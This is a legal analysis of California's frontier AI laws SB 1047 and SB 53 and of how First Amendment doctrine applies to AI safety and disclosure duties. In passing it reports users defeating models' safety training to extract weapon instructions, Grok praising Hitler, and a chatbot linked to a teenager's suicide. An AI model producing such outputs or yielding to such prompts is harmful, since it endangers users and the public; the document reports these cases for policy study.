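The central duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to large frontier developers. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

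1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
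7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself internally so that these processes happen
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models

SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches capability thresholds, testing and security, but it does not specify a threshold, a test or a minimum level of security. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

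A second public document, the transparency report, is required of every frontier developer, large or not, when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

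SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For large developers, the prohibition extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception therefore protects a developer that honestly underestimates a risk only if its estimate was reasonable.

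Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

The table compares the two laws.

| | SB 1047 as enrolled (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some that fine-tune one | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
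| Harm addressed | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer's own framework |
| Published safety document | Safety protocol, with redactions | Safety framework, with redactions |
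| Shutdown | Capability required before training | No requirement |
| Use and release | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Permitted; a transparency report is due at deployment |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but the developer must describe its use of third parties |
| Statement of compliance | Every year, to the attorney general | No requirement |
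| False statements | Prohibited if about the protocol and in violation of other state law | Prohibited if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or the framework, with a good-faith exception |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

### Who sets the safety standard

SB 1047 and SB 53 both require a developer to write a safety plan and follow it, but only SB 1047 requires the plan to meet a standard set by the state.

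Suppose a developer's published framework says it will withhold any model that, in the company's own tests, helps a novice make a biological weapon, but the tests are too easy to pass. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that such weak tests fell short of reasonable care. Under SB 53, a developer that runs the tests it described has complied with its framework. A developer that skips them and releases the model violates SB 53 even if the model turns out to be harmless.

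A court can more easily decide whether a company ran a promised test than whether the remaining risk of a bioweapon was reasonable. The change therefore resolves much of the vagueness complaint against SB 1047. It also removes the prior restraint argument, because SB 53 never forbids a developer from releasing a model on the ground that it is too dangerous.

The disadvantage is that SB 53 rewards modest promises. A company that commits to strict tests takes on a legal risk that a less ambitious competitor avoids. A company can also weaken its framework, and the public may not learn of the change for up to 30 days. But Bommasani and colleagues argue that if companies disclose their safety measures and others verify them, weak practices will attract scrutiny and companies will compete to do better. That depends on customers, investors or officials reading the frameworks and acting on what they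 find.

SB 53 sets some limits on how little a developer can promise. It defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document announcing that the company does none of these things would probably not qualify. The act also leaves duties under other laws in place, including any duty of care that negligence law imposes. SB 1047 would have made due care an enforceable obligation, but the legislature did not write that duty into SB 53. It stated only, in the act's findings, that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

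### Why the design changed

SB 53 avoids several of the constitutional objections to SB 1047, but the public statements of Wiener and the bills' sponsors provide little evidence that its drafters designed it to do so.

Calvin's account of the August 2024 amendments gives practical reasons for many of the changes, but no constitutional ones: premature enforcement, institutional overhead, and the difficulty of specifying tests before training. Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom's criticisms contradicted one another. He also said he looked forward to working with the governor's expert group the following year. In the same release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Nobody quoted in the release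 mentioned the First Amendment.

These statements are weak evidence of private motives. A legislator has little to gain from announcing that an earlier bill was legally vulnerable, and any legal advice Wiener received may have been confidential. The bill texts are better evidence, but they are mixed. SB 53 dropped the release ban and the reasonable care standard, the provisions most open to prior restraint and vagueness claims. But it also dropped the shutdown capability and audit requirements, which a state can defend as regulating conduct, and kept the duties to publish. A drafter worried mainly about compelled speech would have had reason to do the opposite. The August 2024 amendments had already moved in the same direction by substituting publication for filing with a regulator.

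Wiener needed a different bill because he had to win over the governor who had vetoed the last one, but the veto does not explain the form the new bill took. Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant risks in the future and may require further legislation.

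The California Report's influence on SB 53 is better documented. The bill's findings name the report and copy its fourth principle, on aligning incentives in "a robust and transparent evidence environment", word for word. In September 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the working group. The report is also the only documented route by which constitutional advice reached the drafters, because it recommended factual disclosures and cited compelled speech as a reason. That advice may have influenced the "describes how" wording and the findings' call for "objective reporting", but neither phrase proves it, since a law meant simply to produce useful information might use the same words.

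But the legislature did not follow the report on every point. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment essential, but SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they use it. They also advised against using ordinary business measures to define which companies are covered, but SB 53 uses annual revenue.

Industry preferences help explain what remained. In July 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that SB 1047 had a "safety core" worth keeping: companies should have safety plans, be honest with the public about them, and have an incentive to make them effective. It attributed the broad opposition largely to provisions outside that core. Wiener revised the bill based partly on the company's suggestions. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised the revised bill for requiring plans and public honesty about them, according to Campus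 Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's "safety core" than to SB 1047. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53.

The industry's influence is hard to separate from the expert report's, because both favored building on what companies already did. Wiener also favored this before the veto. When the Assembly passed SB 1047, he said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that it "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made voluntarily. SB 53's findings likewise describe publishing safety frameworks as an established industry practice that some developers follow inconsistently.

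Most likely, the veto forced a new design, the expert report supplied a rationale for it, and the companies' existing practices made it politically acceptable. Constitutional concerns may have affected the wording, but there is little evidence that they drove the choice of a disclosure law over a safety standard. That choice also made SB 53 more dependent on compelled-speech doctrine than SB 1047 was, because SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish documents.

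## Writing a duty as conduct or product safety rather than speech

Unlike SB 53's publication duties, several of SB 1047's requirements concerned conduct, such as testing a model and protecting it against theft. A law drafted this way regulates how a company builds, tests, secures or switches off a model, not what the company or the model says. Product safety law works the same way. A state can require cars to have working brakes without raising a First Amendment question.

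A duty that regulates only conduct gets rational basis review, and one that burdens expression as a side effect gets a form of intermediate scrutiny. But language models produce text, so a developer can describe almost any rule about how a model works as a rule about speech.

### How courts separate conduct from speech

The main test for laws that incidentally restrict expression comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War, and a jury convicted him under a federal law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It applied the form of intermediate scrutiny that Lawfare's analysis predicted for SB 1047, which requires the government's interest to be unrelated to suppressing expression. The government wanted draft cards preserved so that it could run the draft, and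 burning one in private would have interfered with that just as much.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) extended this reasoning to conduct that involves words. Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools gave military recruiters less access than other employers. The schools objected that they would have to send emails and post notices for recruiters whose policies they opposed. The Court unanimously held that the law governed what schools had to do, not what they could say, and that the emails were incidental to equal access. A state could similarly argue that requiring a developer to keep test logs is incidental to a duty to test its model.

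The law schools also argued that turning recruiters away was itself a protest. The Court replied that an onlooker would not recognize it as one unless the school explained it, and that explaining ordinary conduct does not turn it into protected expression. By the same logic, a developer could not gain First Amendment protection for skipping a safety test by announcing that it did so on principle.

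*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) limits this approach. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and barred drug companies from using the records in marketing, unless the doctor consented. The state argued that it was regulating a commodity. The Court answered that creating and sharing information is speech, and it struck down the law because it singled out marketing and drug companies. A developer would cite *Sorrell* to argue that a model is a means of creating information and that a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by calling it a product.

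### What the source-code cases held

Three appeals courts have considered whether software is speech when it also does something.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but federal export rules required a license. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999. It held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is expressive when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. Mark and Scher read the decision as excluding object code, the version that a machine runs, because it communicates with a computer instead of a person, but the panel left that question open. The decision is not binding because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced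 a ruling.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) arose from the same export rules, which stopped a law professor from posting encryption programs online for his course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a way to exchange ideas about programming. But the court said the government may regulate what code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny, and sent the case back to the trial court.

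*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most useful of these cases for a state. A hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and a trial judge ordered the magazine's publisher to take it down. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, but it upheld the order under intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc rather than anything the code might communicate to a reader.

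Together these cases protect code to the extent that people read it, but let the state regulate what it does when machines run it. Model weights are closer to the second case, since nobody can read them. *Corley* suggests that a court would apply only intermediate scrutiny to a rule aimed at what weights enable, even if it classed the weights as speech. A federal trial court in New York would have to follow *Corley* in a challenge to the RAISE Act.

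### Salib's argument that outputs are not protected speech

The source-code cases concern the program, not the text it generates. Peter Salib, a law professor, addresses that text in a *Washington University Law Review* article, and the 2024 Lawfare essay on SB 1047 used a shorter version of his argument. Salib argues that nobody can write a rule requiring safe weights because nobody can read a model's weights, and that a rule about training data can't guarantee a safe result. He concludes that regulators have to let a developer train a model, examine what it produces, and attach consequences to dangerous outputs, such as forbidding the model's release.

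Salib also thinks the rules must reach outputs that are only moderately dangerous. Users regularly find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. If a model explains during testing how to make tear gas or rat poison, someone may later get it to explain how to make VX, a nerve agent. An effective law therefore needs a margin for error, which courts applying strict scrutiny tend to treat as poor tailoring. The incitement test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* would be even harder to meet, because it requires intent and imminent harm, and safety rules are meant to work long before harm is imminent.

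Salib's way around these tests is to ask whose speech an output is, and he eliminates the candidates one by one:

- The developer is not speaking, for the reason the Lawfare essay gave: it builds a system to say almost anything.
- The user is not speaking, because people prompt a model to get something they did not already have in mind.
- The model has no constitutional rights. Salib compares it to a foreigner abroad, who can certainly speak but whom the First Amendment does not protect.
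- A corporation has speech rights only on behalf of the people in it, so it cannot claim outputs that are none of those people's speech.

The remaining protections are weaker. If an output resembles the speech of someone without rights, Americans still have an interest in hearing it. Salib argues that the government needs only a legitimate reason to override that interest, relying on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), which let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited. If an output is instead a tool for writing or brainstorming, intermediate scrutiny applies.

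The claim about listeners is the less convincing of the two. *Kleindienst* concerned the border, and Salib's supporting case, *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), concerned interviews with prisoners. Courts defer to the government in both settings for reasons unrelated to speech. An opponent would also cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mailed communist propaganda from abroad because it burdened the Americans who received it, even though the foreign senders had no rights of their own. The tool theory has firmer support in *O'Brien* and *Corley*, so a drafter would be wiser to rely on it.

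### The case that building a model is expressive

Salib concedes that some steps in building a model may be expressive even if its outputs are not. In one common training method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those the raters prefer. A rating can communicate a view about which ideas are good, or it can be just quality control, like a factory worker's rejection of a faulty brake shoe.

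Developers can build a serious argument on that concession. They choose training data and decide what a model should refuse to discuss and how it should treat disputed questions. Some publish long documents on the character and values they want a model to have. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a social media company's choices about other people's posts can be protected speech, and a developer seems to exercise at least as much judgment over text its own system composes. On this view, a state that dictates how a model must behave is doing what Florida did in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), when it ordered newspapers to print replies from politicians they had criticized.

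Civil liberties groups make related arguments. *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), compares AI to the printing press and the camera, and warns that broad AI bills interfere with "editorial judgment in AI design". FIRE says fraud and other misconduct remain illegal whether or not someone uses AI, so states should punish the person rather than the tool. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued in April 2026 that AI output is speech, not conduct. He thinks the alternative, letting officials decide what a model may output, is clearly worse.

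Salib answers that shaping a speaker is different from speaking. A mother who teaches her child to be kind is not herself saying the kind things her child says. This argument is weaker when a developer has trained the model to handle a subject, such as politics, in a particular way.

Companies have also undercut their free-speech claims in their own statements. xAI argued in its Colorado suit that every choice in building Grok is expressive. But when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update independent of the underlying model, according to Stanger and Schneier's *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026). They also note that OpenAI invoked the First Amendment in a suit over a teenager's suicide while saying it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Defendants may plead inconsistent defenses, but a state could use such statements as evidence that developers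 do not regard outputs as their own message.

Even if developers won the expressive argument completely, they would still have to follow conduct rules, just as a newspaper has to obey the fire code at its printing plant. The argument is a real threat to laws that tell developers how a model should answer, but it has much less force against a law that requires them to lock the server room.

### Two rulings on outputs and algorithms

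Two federal trial judges have ruled on versions of these arguments, and in both cases the company lost at an early stage.

The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot sued the company in Florida. Character.AI moved to dismiss the case, a stage at which the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. According to Stanger and Schneier, the company mainly argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words and that the chatbot was a service, which would put it outside product liability law. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected both arguments. She let the company invoke its users' rights but was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. She allowed the product claims to proceed where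 they concerned defects in the app's design rather than ideas expressed in it.

The ruling deferred the question of whether outputs are speech, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before any appeals court considered it. Other courts still have to decide it. A widow has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

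The other ruling concerns social media, but its reasoning is more detailed. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing minors feeds personalized from their past behavior unless a parent consents. A trade group's facial challenge to that rule failed in September 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that the group had not met the *Moody* standard for such challenges. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then brought as-applied challenges with evidence about their own algorithms.

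Judge Edward Davila ruled against all three companies in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (August 5, 2026). He divided the making of a feed into two stages. A platform first removes or demotes posts that violate its written standards. It then ranks the rest by predicting, for example, how likely a user is to like a video or watch it to the end. The judge accepted that the first stage is expressive because it reflects moral judgments, such as a decision that hate speech is bad. He found no comparable judgment in the ranking. He reasoned that a platform that shows someone cat videos holds no view about cats, and that its feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's apparent interests.

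The companies replied that their engineers design the algorithms and choose the goals. Davila answered that human involvement cannot make a process expressive if the process conveys no message. He also rejected the claim that the law violated users' right to receive information, since minors could still search for any video. Because he found no protected expression, he never had to apply *O'Brien* or any other First Amendment test.

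The distinction has drawn criticism. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects to protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) calls the decision a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The ruling is provisional. Davila noted that further evidence could show the provisions to be unconstitutional, and the companies have appealed. Later in August he refused to block the law during the appeal, finding that compliance would not cause the companies irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). California filed its brief in October (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

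Both sides can use this reasoning in disputes over AI safety laws. A state can argue that a chatbot answering a chemistry question is like the ranking algorithm, because the developer has no view about the answer. But a developer's written policy on what its model must refuse closely resembles a platform's community standards, which Davila treated as expressive. A law that rewrites that policy would therefore be at more risk of being struck down than one that requires the developer to test the model.

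### One safeguard drafted three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from using AI models to make biological weapons. It could write the safeguard in any of these ways:

| Duty | Sample wording | Test it would probably meet |
|---|---|---|
| Output ban | "A developer shall not offer a model that provides instructions for producing a pathogen capable of causing mass casualties." | Strict scrutiny, unless the court accepts that outputs are not protected speech |
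| Testing and mitigation | "Before offering a model, a developer shall test whether it materially helps an untrained person produce such a pathogen, and shall take reasonable care to reduce that risk." | Rational basis for the testing; intermediate scrutiny for the mitigation |
| Security of weights | "A developer shall protect the weights of an unreleased model against theft and unauthorized copying." | Rational basis |

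The output ban defines what it forbids by subject, so it is content-based on its face. Salib would reply with *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld zoning rules for adult cinemas because they targeted crime in the neighborhood rather than the films. But in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a law that was content-based on its face, regardless of the government's motive. The ban might still survive, because preventing mass death is about as compelling as a state interest can be and the sample wording is narrow. It would be less likely to survive if the legislature added the margin for error that Salib considers necessary by also banning, for example, general advice on growing bacteria.

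The testing duty resembles the law in *FAIR*, since it requires a company to act and any records are incidental. Mitigation is closer to speech because developers often reduce this risk by training a model to refuse questions. But they can also leave certain papers out of the training data, verify the identity of customers who want advanced biology features, or watch accounts for signs of misuse. A court that sees a real choice among these methods has good reason to treat any effect on outputs as incidental. The state's interest in preventing an epidemic is unrelated to suppressing ideas, which satisfies the *O'Brien* requirement that most often causes difficulty.

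The security duty raises the fewest problems because a thief's access to a file communicates nothing on the developer's behalf. Without the word "unreleased", the duty could stop a developer from publishing its own weights, and a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny under *Corley*.

In this example, the security duty is the easiest to defend, but it does nothing about a paying customer who asks the model for help. The output ban addresses that customer most directly but is the most likely to fail in court. A legislature could enact all three provisions in separate sections, so that a ruling against the ban would not necessarily affect the others.

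### When a product rule is treated as a speech rule

Courts look past a law's label to its purpose and practical effect. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government defended a ban on material support for terrorist groups as a regulation of conduct. The Supreme Court agreed that the ban generally regulated conduct. But the challengers wanted to teach such groups how to use international law peacefully, so in their case communicating a message triggered the ban. The Court therefore applied a more demanding test than *O'Brien*'s. It still upheld the ban, which is somewhat encouraging for states that want to regulate AI to prevent bioweapons.

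One design rule in SB 976 failed even though it sounds like a rule about a product feature. It let parents turn off the display of how many "likes" a post has received. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* reports that the appeals court found the provision content-based. It failed strict scrutiny because the state could have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters instead. The court left the rule on personalized feeds in force. The difference is that the like-count provision singled out a particular piece of information.

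An AI law has the same problem if developers can comply only by changing lawful answers. FIRE objects to proposals that would forbid training chatbots to provide "emotional support", and regards them as direct regulation of a conversation's tone and content. Such a bill may be framed as a rule about training, but a developer can obey it only by making the model say different things. FIRE also warns that broad liability can indirectly pressure developers to suppress lawful outputs as a precaution.

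A Minnesota law may test whether courts will treat a ban on a tool as a restriction on expression. The state banned "nudification" technology, which people use to make fake nude images from ordinary photographs, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban as a restriction on expression. Mike Masnick, in a post under Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* tag, condemns the technology but considers the ban far too broad.

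Drafters can reduce this risk by defining the harm in terms of its physical consequences and giving developers several ways to comply. They can exclude information that is already public, but only if doing so doesn't make liability depend on the content of a model's output. They also need to be careful with legislative findings. In *Sorrell*, Vermont's legislature had found that drug companies' marketing made the debate over medicines one-sided, and the Supreme Court quoted the findings as evidence that the state wanted to suppress a message. Findings for a biological-weapons safeguard should therefore describe deaths and outbreaks rather than dangerous ideas.

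## Where courts draw the line between required facts and required opinions

A state that wants the public to know how a company manages a danger has to make the company disclose it, because the public can't learn this from rules about conduct. Whether the requirement survives in court depends largely on whether judges see the required statement as a fact or an opinion. Courts have drawn this line in cases about pregnancy clinics, social media, greenhouse gases and AI training data, mostly when ruling on requests for preliminary injunctions.

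### Abortion notices and the word "uncontroversial"

*Zauderer*'s requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" became much more important after *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018).

The case concerned a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. Licensed clinics had to post a notice, with a phone number, that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they had no medical license. The lower courts refused to block the law, but the Supreme Court reversed, five to four.

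The clinics' notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to it. The notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and it concerned abortion, which the Court called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority added that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because California could have advertised its programs itself.

The unlicensed centers' notice also failed, even though it stated a plain fact about the centers themselves. California had no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics, and the law required a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. A legislature therefore needs evidence of the problem it is trying to solve even when it requires disclosure of a simple fact.

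In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court did not explain what makes a true statement controversial, and the Ninth Circuit has since given two answers. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made retailers warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. People disagreed about the danger, but the court applied *Zauderer* because the ordinance did not force retailers to "take sides in a heated political controversy". In later cases, a scientific dispute was enough to make a warning controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite rulings against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and baked food, and for the weedkiller glyphosate.

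In the glyphosate case, *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the panel applied intermediate scrutiny and found that California had less burdensome ways to spread its message than making sellers deliver it. Judge Schroeder dissented, objecting to the majority's reliance on a case about abortion access. She said the Supreme Court had given no guidance on compelled commercial speech in consumer protection.

### Reports on content moderation

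California passed AB 587 in 2022 to make large social media companies explain how they moderate content. Each company had to post its terms of service and send the attorney general a twice-yearly report, which the attorney general would publish. The report had to state whether the company's terms defined certain categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and give any definitions. The company also had to describe how it enforced its rules and report how many posts it had acted against.

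X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused an injunction. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the reports on content categories were not commercial speech and that requiring them would probably fail strict scrutiny. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

The state had defended AB 587 as a transparency measure. The panel replied that a transparency law gets strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. It suggested, as Sokhansanj and Arnold point out, that a state could make a company disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies. AB 587 also made a company explain, under headings the legislature had chosen, its approach to what the panel called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". A platform that had never defined "extremism" would have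 to say so publicly, and its critics would treat the answer as a political position.

The panel also described narrower laws that might survive review. One would require a company to disclose whether it moderates certain categories of speech, without requiring it to define those categories publicly.

The law failed even under *Moody*'s demanding standard for facial challenges. Every covered company had to file the same kind of report, so every application raised the same First Amendment problem. A challenger can make that argument against most reporting laws, since they tend to require the same information from every company.

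The Ninth Circuit also blocked reports on risks to children in a separate 2024 case, because companies had to "opine on" harmful content.

### A company's emissions, its suppliers' emissions and its climate risk

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (November 9, 2026), the Ninth Circuit accepted one kind of disclosure and rejected two others. Having both results in one opinion makes the case the most useful of these rulings for a drafter.

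In October 2023, Governor Newsom signed the two laws at issue. Senator Wiener wrote SB 253, which covers companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. SB 261 covers those with more than $500 million. According to The Dispute Index, the opinion's estimate is that SB 253 applies to about 1,971 companies and SB 261 to about 2,675.

SB 253 requires yearly figures for greenhouse gas emissions in three categories, called scopes, and SB 261 requires a report every two years on climate-related financial risk. For a trucking company, the duties would work out roughly like this:

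- **Scope 1** covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as the diesel its trucks burn.
- **Scope 2** covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys, such as the power for its warehouses.
- **Scope 3** covers other indirect emissions from sources it does not own or control, such as the factory that built its trucks.
- **The climate-risk report** covers the harm that climate change may do to the company's finances, whether from floods or from new fuel taxes, and the measures the company has adopted in response.

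The plaintiffs included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). In August 2025, Judge Otis Wright refused to block either climate disclosure law. He classed the disclosures as commercial speech. He also accepted that some applications might be unconstitutional but, as Latham & Watkins explains, did not think this was enough for a facial challenge under *Moody*.

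On appeal, the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold and left SB 253 in force. Its two-sentence order, *United States of America Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (2025), gives no reasons. The business groups had already asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and they withdrew that request after the order, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that when the panel heard argument in January 2026, it asked mostly about how to separate standardized data from narrative that depends on judgment.

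The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that none of the required speech was commercial. Its lawyer told the panel that the disclosures were not "closely tethered" to any product or transaction, since they applied to everything a company sold and appeared outside any advertisement, according to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*. In its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025), the Chamber also argued that SB 253 compelled speech that was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

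Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a divided panel, disagreed about emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy. She viewed the relevant transaction as investment. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparing the emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may signal a risk of lower returns. She also stressed that no company had to accept blame, attach moral weight to its emissions or endorse California's climate policy.

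The majority therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available. It accepted that the state had substantial interests in giving investors accurate data and in reducing emissions. On emissions, it relied on studies that found cuts of about 7 to 8 percent where governments required this kind of reporting. The Chamber argued that California could have covered only publicly traded companies or produced its own estimates, but the court did not think intermediate scrutiny required either.

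California also claimed an interest in stopping misleading environmental advertising. The court rejected that interest, Morrison Foerster reports, because the record did not show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled anyone. The state's other interests were enough without it.

The court called Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers, "insufficiently tethered" to the company's own operations and capital transactions. It therefore treated the required reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. A company can report these emissions only by collecting data from businesses it does not control or by using industry averages. The court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify requiring the reports when the state could encourage voluntary ones or publish its own estimates. It also thought a supplier's emissions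 revealed too little about an investor's risk. California had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

The court found all of SB 261, the climate-risk reporting law, likely unconstitutional. It gave two reasons for treating risk reports differently from emissions figures, and the trucking example shows them most clearly.

A company can calculate last year's diesel emissions from its fuel receipts, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. To report its climate risk, the company has to predict whether legislators will restrict diesel, whether someone will sue, and whether customers will think less of it. Honest managers with the same information could give different answers, and nobody could check those answers at the time.

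SB 261 also required value judgments. Companies had to assess how climate change should influence their business models and planning. The court said this meant answering "a speculative and contested policy question". A company that thinks climate regulation is misguided would have to discuss its own future within a framework based on the opposite view. The majority called the required content "subjective ideological assessments" and applied strict scrutiny.

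The part of the report about measures a company had adopted was closer to fact, because a company can describe those without predicting anything. But SB 261 required the measures to be ones that responded to the risks the company had identified, so this part depended on the company's opinion about those risks, and the court did not let it stand. A legislature that wants such facts would do better to require them separately.

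The court found that SB 261 failed strict scrutiny because California could pursue its goals in ways that restricted speech less, such as offering incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly. An emissions limit would usually cost a company far more than a report, but it compels no speech, and strict scrutiny compares burdens on speech. This reasoning favors the conduct rules that states can write for AI testing and security. It is less helpful when the state lacks the power or the knowledge to regulate the conduct. California cannot easily limit what a company emits in Ohio, for instance, and the business groups had also argued that the federal Clean Air Act preempted both disclosure laws.

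Companies still had to file their first Scope 1 and 2 reports on November 10, the day after the ruling. Because the panel split, WilmerHale expects one side to seek further review.

### Training-data summaries

*xAI v. Bonta* is the first of these disputes to concern an AI company's account of its own technology. AB 2013 lists 12 topics that a developer must cover in a summary on its website. Among them, according to Popular AI, are:

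- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, for which ranges are sometimes acceptable
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether it also used synthetic data

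The law has no size threshold, so it covers a small startup as well as xAI. It applies to systems released since January 1, 2022.

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction in January 2026. It called the law "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reported. It also made free-speech and vagueness claims.

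Judge Bernal denied the motion on March 4. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they gave people information to compare AI models on the market. xAI cited a legislative analysis to argue that California's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias. The judge answered that the cited language came from a supporter's testimony, not from a legislator or the statute, and that the law did not require developers to discuss bias.

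Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he seemed inclined to regard the summaries as purely factual and uncontroversial, which would ordinarily point to *Zauderer*. He chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising, and he thought AB 2013 was "even further afield" from that setting. *Central Hudson* is harder for the state to satisfy, but Bernal thought it was too early to decide whether the law required more disclosure than was necessary for its purpose.

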